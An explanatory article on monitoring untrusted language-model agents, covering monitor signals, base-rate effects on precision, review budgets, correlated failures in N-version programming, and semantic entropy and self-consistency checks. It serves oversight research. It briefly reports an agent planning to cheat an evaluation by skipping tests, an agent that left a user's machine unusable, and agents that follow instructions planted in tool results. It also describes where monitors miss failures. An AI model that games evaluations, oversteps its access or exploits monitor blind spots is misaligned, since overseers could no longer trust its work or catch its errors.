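# Monitoring untrusted language models: redundancy and cross-checking of uncertain outputs

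## What a monitor over a language model does

A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, after training on very large amounts of writing. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. At each step, the model writes either a message or a command to a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a piece of code to run. The tool's result is added to the text so far, and the model continues from there. Some runs go on for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. A monitor is a program, another model or a person that examines a model's outputs, actions or internal activity and scores them or flags them for blocking or further review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used as monitors, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. A language model used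 this way is prone to many of the same errors as the system it monitors.

An untrusted model is one whose outputs may be wrong or against its instructions, so someone has to check them before relying on them. The model may make a mistake, such as misreading a request, inventing an order number, or stopping halfway through a task and ending with a fluent reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls such a failure silent when the run produces no error message and no crash. The model may also act against its instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping software tests. This is reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The outcome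 alone does not always show whether a model made a mistake or acted against its instructions. Ezell and colleagues also cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left the machine unusable.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Researchers in AI control, a separate line of work, design safeguards meant to hold even if a model deliberately tries to subvert them.

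### What a monitor can see

A monitor may see only the model's final output, such as an answer, a report or finished code. It may also see the model's actions, meaning its tool calls and their results. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer or action, and a monitor can read that too. Messages, tool calls and any available reasoning make up the transcript of a run. A developer with access to the model itself can also monitor its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally at each step. This is often done with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations. A monitor can also check the state of the outside system, such as whether a refund is in the database or whether a file exists.

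Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts and judged the chain of thought to be currently the most informative of these signals, though changes in models significantly threaten its usefulness. They considered monitoring actions alone a minimum safeguard, adequate where a harmful act is plainly incriminating. They found methods that read activations promising but too immature to make up for losses in other kinds of monitoring, although developers have begun to deploy simple probes.

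Monitors can differ widely in how well they detect failures. In their main experiment, Naagarajan and Streif had an agent serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and used the final state of the database to decide whether each run had succeeded. They compared monitors on 660 runs by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, read every transcript in full and scored 0.433, no better than chance. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716, since failed runs tended to be longer. Measuring how far the agent's activations strayed from those in successful runs gave 0.787.

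Naagarajan and Streif attribute the judge's failure to the text it reads, which does not show whether a run succeeded. A successful run and an abandoned one can end in the same polite hand-off to a human. They tested one judge with one prompt, but they cite parallel work in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 on a related test. Activations do not solve the problem either, since the activation measure fell to 0.624 on the 73 failures in which no tool had returned an error.

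Monitors with access to the same run can also differ in what they judge. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, partly on runs in which a tool's result contained a planted instruction. On those runs, monitors that judged the agent's action reached an AUROC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52.

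### What a monitor can do, and when

When a monitor flags something, the system can block it, ask the model a further question, escalate to a person or a stronger monitor, or just log it for later investigation. Asking a further question can be worthwhile. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers improved detection by asking a model follow-up questions and passing its new reasoning to the monitor. Operators can also combine responses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that uses probes, a reviewing model and investigating agents before humans respond.

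Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: its view (which part of the transcript it sees), its cadence (at which messages it makes a judgement) and its scoring function. They mark a window in each harmful run, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when a tool call completes the harm. In one simulated run, the agent commits to a harmful step at message 25 and mails out stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted an agent that had done nothing wrong, while one at message 71 would have helped only investigators. The median window was two messages long in runs with a planted instruction.

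Checking each action before it runs delays every action, including harmless ones. Checking afterwards avoids this delay, and it is enough when someone can undo the damage, as when a shop reverses a wrong refund. An earlier check is needed for actions such as sending data outside the company, which nobody can reverse.

### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

Most monitors score each item. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every item that scores above it. The catch rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of bad items that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds.

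A reviewer who opens a flagged item needs a different figure, the precision: the share of flagged items that are in fact bad. Precision depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad before any checking:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Take 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad, and a monitor with a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

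| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Good | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,930 | 949,070 | 1,000,000 |

About 2% of the flags are real, or one in 52. The monitor is still useful, because a flagged transcript is about 19 times more likely to be bad than one picked at random, and only about one in 47,000 unflagged transcripts is bad. But reading the 98% catch rate as the chance that a flag is right overstates that chance by a factor of about 50. Catching all 1,000 bad transcripts would raise precision only from 1.92% to 1.96%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

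Computer security faced this problem long before language models. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs both a low false-alarm rate and a high catch rate. Erbacher believed that the field still had no clear idea two decades later of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

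Results for monitors of AI agents need the same care. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, one LLM judge had a catch rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, close to the figures in the example, but its precision was 60%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the base rate, because 8.1% of the runs in the test were bad. *StepShield* treats this rate as realistic, which would mean that roughly one run in twelve goes wrong. If one in a thousand did, the same judge would have a precision of 1.7%. Naagarajan and Streif report a precision of 98% for their combined detector on a set of runs of which 87% had failed. They calculate that, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

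A detector with a high AUROC can still produce far more false alerts than true ones. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold aimed at catching 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of runs. Its false-alarm rate also rose from 11.8% on ordinary harmless runs to 38.7% on a set of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Everyday work includes many difficult cases. For example, the 125 test actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) include a command that deletes a folder of downloaded code packages, which looks destructive but is routine for programmers.

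### Review time fixes the threshold

At five minutes each, the 50,930 flags in the example would take people more than 4,200 hours to review. If the team has only 200 hours, it can review 2,400 flags, so the threshold has to rise until the monitor produces no more than that. The false-alarm rate would then be between 0.14% and 0.24%, depending on the catch rate. If the monitor still catches 60% of bad transcripts at that threshold, the reviewers will see 600 bad transcripts and 1,800 good ones, and the other 400 bad ones will go unreviewed.

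So a team of this size should choose its monitor by the catch rate at a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. AUROC is a poor guide to this because it summarizes the whole ROC curve, most of which lies at false-alarm rates too high for the team to use. Published tests often use much higher rates than 0.2%. Pramod and colleagues include a review budget in their test by capping the false-alarm rate, but they set the cap at 10%, and Naagarajan and Streif use the same figure for their main results. On the million transcripts above, that rate would produce almost 100,000 false flags. Even a rate of 1%, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, and a single run can contain many actions.

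A monitor's burden also depends on whether a flag affects one call or the whole run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that examined individual tool calls for leaks. It caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent refused to leak, and 24% of its flags were correct. Reviewers may be able to handle this load if each flag sends them only one call. But halting every run at its first flag would have stopped 59% of runs, compared with about 69% if the flags had fallen independently.

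Reading every flag can be worthwhile even when precision is low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out when an agent should hand a decision to a person instead of acting on its own prediction. Handing over uses labour worth c, and acting on a wrong prediction causes a larger loss, w. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × w, so the agent should hand over whenever p is below 1 − c/w. If a review takes five minutes and an error wastes a hundred, that threshold is 95%. By the same comparison, reading every flag in the worked example is worthwhile if missing a bad transcript causes a loss greater than the labour of 52 reviews, which is easily true of a leaked customer database but not of a clumsy summary.

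This reasoning assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that more reviewing hours can be bought, and that a reviewer checks the last flag as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops the last assumption and models a reviewer who tires, though only in simulation, without human subjects. If attention fades as the queue grows, lowering the threshold could lead reviewers to catch fewer bad items.

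Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor of this quality should rank runs for review. The team reviews them from the highest score down until it runs out of time, so the time available sets the threshold.

### Four kinds of second check

Another way to deal with 50,000 false flags is to recheck them with a method that costs less than human review. Redundancy means using several checks because any one of them can fail. A cross-check compares a result with one from another method, model, person or record. How much a second check adds depends on what it shares with the first.

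The easiest option is to run the same model again. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run may not repeat a chance error, but it will probably repeat a misreading caused by the model's training or an ambiguous prompt.

Checking with a different model removes errors peculiar to one model's training, but not errors that both models learned from the same public text. It also can't supply information missing from the material it checks. The five judges that stayed below 0.65 differed from one another but all read the same kind of transcript.

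A second check that uses a different method draws on different evidence. Naagarajan and Streif compared their activation measure with a text-only measure on an earlier set of 165 runs. Of the 144 runs that failed, both measures flagged 62, only the activation measure flagged 18, and only the text measure flagged 28. The activation measure picked up well-formed commands with invented details, such as a placeholder order number, while the text measure picked up short hand-offs to a human. Both missed the remaining 36 runs, compared with about 24 expected if their errors were unrelated. This tendency of two checks to fail on the same items more often than independence would predict is called error correlation.

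Flagging a run when either measure flags it would have caught 75% of the failures, but it would also have raised the false alarms of both. Naagarajan and Streif combined the two measures with a check for tool errors. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 63.2% of failures, against 62.5% for the text measure alone. At a rate of 5% the gain was larger, 57.6% against 49.3%. They set these thresholds using only 21 successful runs, so the exact sizes of the gains mean little.

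An outside record is evidence that does not depend on the model's own account, such as a database entry, a server log or a bank statement. In the airline and shop experiment, the database served as ground truth, the correct label used to score a check, and it resolved questions the judge could not answer from the transcript. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can consult them. A record helps only if someone knows what it should contain. The test in that experiment included the correct actions for every task, and Naagarajan and Streif note that a judge with the task description and access to the database would be solving a different problem that takes more resources. There may be no record to consult for a summary, a forecast or legal advice.

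## Twenty-seven independently written programs that failed together

The activation measure and the text measure in the airline and shop experiment missed more runs together than chance would explain, although they used different evidence. Software engineers encountered similar shared errors in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, and a computer runs every version on the same input and uses the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

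John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) described aircraft and railway systems that already used separately written programs. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system when the outputs diverged. A signalling system around Gothenburg turned the lights red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system could detect an error that both programs made. Some advocates expected voting to make up for less testing of each version, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

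### The experiment

Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. They had 27 students in graduate and final-year classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, test them against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition, for example, was that a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

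Knight and Leveson tried to rule out the ordinary reasons for shared errors. They rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email. They also supplied a function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out common faults.

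They ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the average version failed about 700 times. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
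|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Even independent programs would sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so the statistical test has to allow for this. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no version fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For the failure rates in the experiment, two or more versions would be expected to fail on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number was ten times higher. Knight and Leveson found a gap of 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

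The effect is even clearer in individual pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. That omission made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

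### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answers them point by point.

The critics mainly argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 versions, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its results also contradicted the assumption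 that versions fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

Critics also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the resulting failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than in any comparable experiment that had published one. Another objection was that the six-page specification left little room for diversity compared with the 64-page one used at UCLA. Knight and Leveson thought the opposite, because the longer specification prescribed algorithms and the order of calculation, which made the versions more alike.

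The objection to using students is harder to dismiss, though the critics had used students too. Professionals might make fewer errors, but their errors wouldn't necessarily coincide less. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

The reply also reports that, averaged over groups of three versions, voting cut the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson claimed only that reliability figures calculated by assuming independence could be far too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless.

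Industry remained divided over this approach. Airbus used separately developed software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure traced to software design in systems built this way, but they found too little data to say whether the same effort would have achieved more elsewhere.

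### Why separate work does not give independent failures

A year before the journal paper on the 27 programs, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically that programmers who never communicate should still be expected to produce programs that fail together. They imagined a large population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x. If someone draws two programs at random, both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users supply gives

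P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term is the independence prediction. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program's failure more likely. The formula describes the average pair, so a particular pair can still do better than independence.

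In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults instead of programs, redefining θ as the probability that a method misses a given fault. For a monitor, θ(x) is the probability of missing bad transcript x.

Take 1,000 bad transcripts and a check that misses 10% of them on average. If all are equally hard, θ is 0.1 throughout, and two runs of the check both miss 0.1² = 1%, or 10 transcripts. Now suppose that the check misses one tenth of the transcripts 91% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. The average is still 10%, since 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the joint miss rate is

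0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0829

or about 83 transcripts. The first run leaves 100 bad transcripts unflagged and the second finds only 17 of them. It would take 25 runs to bring the number below the 10 that independence promised after two.

Smaller variations in difficulty can also matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail, and the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A voting system still needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, while five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently. If more than half of the population fails on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

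Measuring joint failures directly could settle how strongly two checks are related, but such failures are rare by design. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Monitors have less extreme targets. With 100 transcripts known to be bad, a team would expect about eight joint misses in the second case above and one under independence, which is enough of a difference to tell the two apart. The same sample would be too small to distinguish a joint miss rate of one in 100 from one in 500.

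### Checks with different weaknesses

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two development teams to use deliberately different methods, so that what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. Each method then has its own function, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

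P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each check again has a 91% chance of missing a bad transcript in its own hardest tenth and a 1% chance of missing any other. The number of bad transcripts that both checks miss then depends on how much their hardest tenths overlap.

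| Hard transcripts shared by the two checks | Missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All | 83 |
| Half | 42 |
| One tenth, as expected by chance | 10 |
| None | 2 |

Both checks miss 10% in every row, so a team can't tell from their separate scores which row applies. A team choosing a second monitor therefore also needs to know which items the first one misses. A second monitor with a somewhat worse overall score could be the better choice if it catches those items.

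Better-than-independent results are possible in theory, but Littlewood, Popov and colleagues thought them unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They found them more plausible for methods of finding faults, because an engineer can choose one method for the faults that another handles badly. Using a different method does not guarantee such a result. The activation and text measures, for example, had a positive covariance.

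### Flag if either check flags, or only if both do

With two monitors, an operator also has to decide what to do when they disagree. Under the either-flags rule, an item gets a flag if at least one monitor flags it. A bad item then escapes only if both monitors miss it, but a false alarm from either one is enough to flag a good item. The both-flag rule has the opposite effect. If m stands for a monitor's miss rate and f for its false-alarm rate, then:

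- either flags: misses = P(both miss); false alarms = f_A + f_B − P(both false-alarm)
- both flag: misses = m_A + m_B − P(both miss); false alarms = P(both false-alarm)

The earlier example of a million transcripts, 1,000 of them bad, shows what this means for reviewers. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of the bad transcripts and flags 5% of the good ones. In the correlated rows below, misses follow the pattern that left 83 bad transcripts unflagged. Good transcripts also vary, with one in twenty looking suspicious, and each monitor flags 81% of the suspicious ones and 1% of the others.

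| Rule | Errors | Bad transcripts missed | Good transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | – | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Either flags | Independent | 10 | 97,400 | 1.0% |
| Either flags | Correlated | 83 | 67,000 | 1.3% |
| Both flag | Independent | 190 | 2,500 | 24% |
| Both flag | Correlated | 117 | 32,900 | 2.6% |

At five minutes per flag, reviewing one monitor's flags would take more than 4,200 hours. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the both-flag rule would cut this to about 276 hours. With correlated errors, the rule cuts it only to about 2,800 hours, because the monitors tend to flag the same harmless transcripts. Correlation also removes most of the reduction in misses from the either-flags rule.

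The either-flags rule suits cases where a miss does great harm and a false alarm does little, as when a train stops at a red light for no reason. Under this rule, the second monitor must examine every item the first has not flagged. Under the both-flag rule, it examines only what the first has flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive to run. But an operator can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold of a single monitor, so a fair comparison of the both-flag rule with a single monitor uses their catch rates at the same false-alarm rate.

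### The experiment repeated with language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment, replacing the 27 programmers with AI agents that write and run code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

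Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the agent system often made no difference. There were 146 pairs in which the two programs were written in different languages and both had failures, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

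Most of these failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is convincing for two conditions on angles, where the wording allows two formulas that round differently. The circle error looks more like the forgotten 180 degrees of 1986, a geometry mistake that many programmers could easily make.

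Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting removed the failures that only one program in a group had. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, because two or three members shared the same error. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

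A single specification might be unusual, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, provide a useful broader test. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 programming-contest problems, which have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Rewording the prompt made little difference, and no combination beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

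Their baseline treats all ordinary tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shared failure reflects differences in difficulty between tests, which is the variance term in the Eckhardt–Lee formula. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found shared causes behind failures that looked unrelated. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They relied on overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged.

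## Asking the same model several times

Running the same model again is the least independent second check, but it needs no second model, outside record or labelled examples of past errors. Differences between runs can also reveal errors, because if a model gives three incompatible answers to one question, at least two are wrong.

Semantic entropy is a score of how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They wanted to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly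 answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next.

### From ten answers to one score

The method asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge entailment with the question as context, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

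It then calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose seven of the ten answers name KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names some other protein. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats. If all ten answers instead wrongly name KRAS G12D, they form a single group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

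| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

This calculation is the discrete version of the method, which treats all ten answers as equally probable. The main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of each answer. The two versions performed about equally well, but the discrete version needs only the text of the answers.

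Without the grouping step, ten sentences stating the same fact in different words would score 2.30. But grouping errors can also make a correct answer look uncertain. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the program put "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" in separate groups.

### How well it predicted errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). They left out the background passages supplied with some questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. For each question they also generated one answer with very little randomness, and tested whether the entropy of the ten samples predicted whether this answer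 was wrong.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own probability that its answer is true, after it has seen the alternatives and some solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | The probabilities of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's activations and labelled answers | 0.687 |

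The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

Two long answers to the same question may differ because they cover different subjects, so Farquhar and colleagues checked the claims in long answers separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over each claim's questions, predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

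### Why consistent errors escape

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability q each time. The chance that at least one of ten samples differs is 1 − q¹⁰. This is 99.9% if q is 0.5, but 40% if q is 0.95 and 10% if q is 0.99. Fifty samples would raise the last figure to 39%, but they would also produce more disagreement on questions that the model answers correctly 99% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they don't show which answer is true.

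In terms of the Eckhardt–Lee formula, the samples are independent once the question is fixed, and joint failures come from questions the model usually gets wrong. Farquhar and colleagues list several causes of such errors, including misconceptions in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and a model that "lies" to obtain a reward. They say these need separate methods. In a 2024 University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar said the most dangerous failures are those in which a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

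The AUROC of 0.790 measures detection of all wrong answers, including those the model gives consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. It is still the relevant figure for an operator who wants to find every kind of error.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated self-consistent errors from other errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, depending on the model and the question set, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of this gap follows from the definition, which selects errors whose samples don't vary in meaning. Scores below 0.5 are possible because some correct answers do vary.

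In their tests of nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore cannot detect a larger share of the errors that larger models still make.

### Taking the most common answer

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, uses the same kind of samples to choose an answer. The model works through a problem several times, and a program returns the most common final answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the method assumes that a complex problem has several routes to one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers. For the 7–2–1 split above, self-consistency returns KRAS G12C, while the semantic entropy of 0.80 may lead someone to check that answer.

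Voting helps only when the model's most common answer is correct. On a question with two possible answers, voting over five samples raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but lowers it from 40% to 32%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the expected accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 56.6% of the questions and that of Llama-3-8B on 65.7%. But overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. These small models usually get such questions wrong, so voting often removes a small chance of a lucky correct answer, but larger gains on a minority of questions outweigh these losses.

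More seriously for monitoring, agreement among a model's samples did not show when to trust the vote. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

### Agreement in stronger models

GPT-4.1 also often repeated the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 family models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, barely below the model's overall error rate of 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate.

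Some of this agreement may have come from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error are wide with so few questions. A few GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong official answer, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it was not. In a smaller test of Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time when at least 80% of its ten samples agreed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

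Disagreement was much more useful on an easier test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, five times each. The six stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. Voting raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Ku concludes that their errors are deterministic and hard to correct by sampling.

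GPT-5's results do not fit that conclusion well. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of its 28 errors and introducing none. Its five answers differed on about 75 questions. A monitor that flagged those questions would have caught at least 64% of the errors in GPT-5's first answers and flagged at most 5.6% of the correct ones. The results may differ from Ding's because of how difficult the questions were, since a model that is right 97% of the time has few questions that it usually gets wrong.

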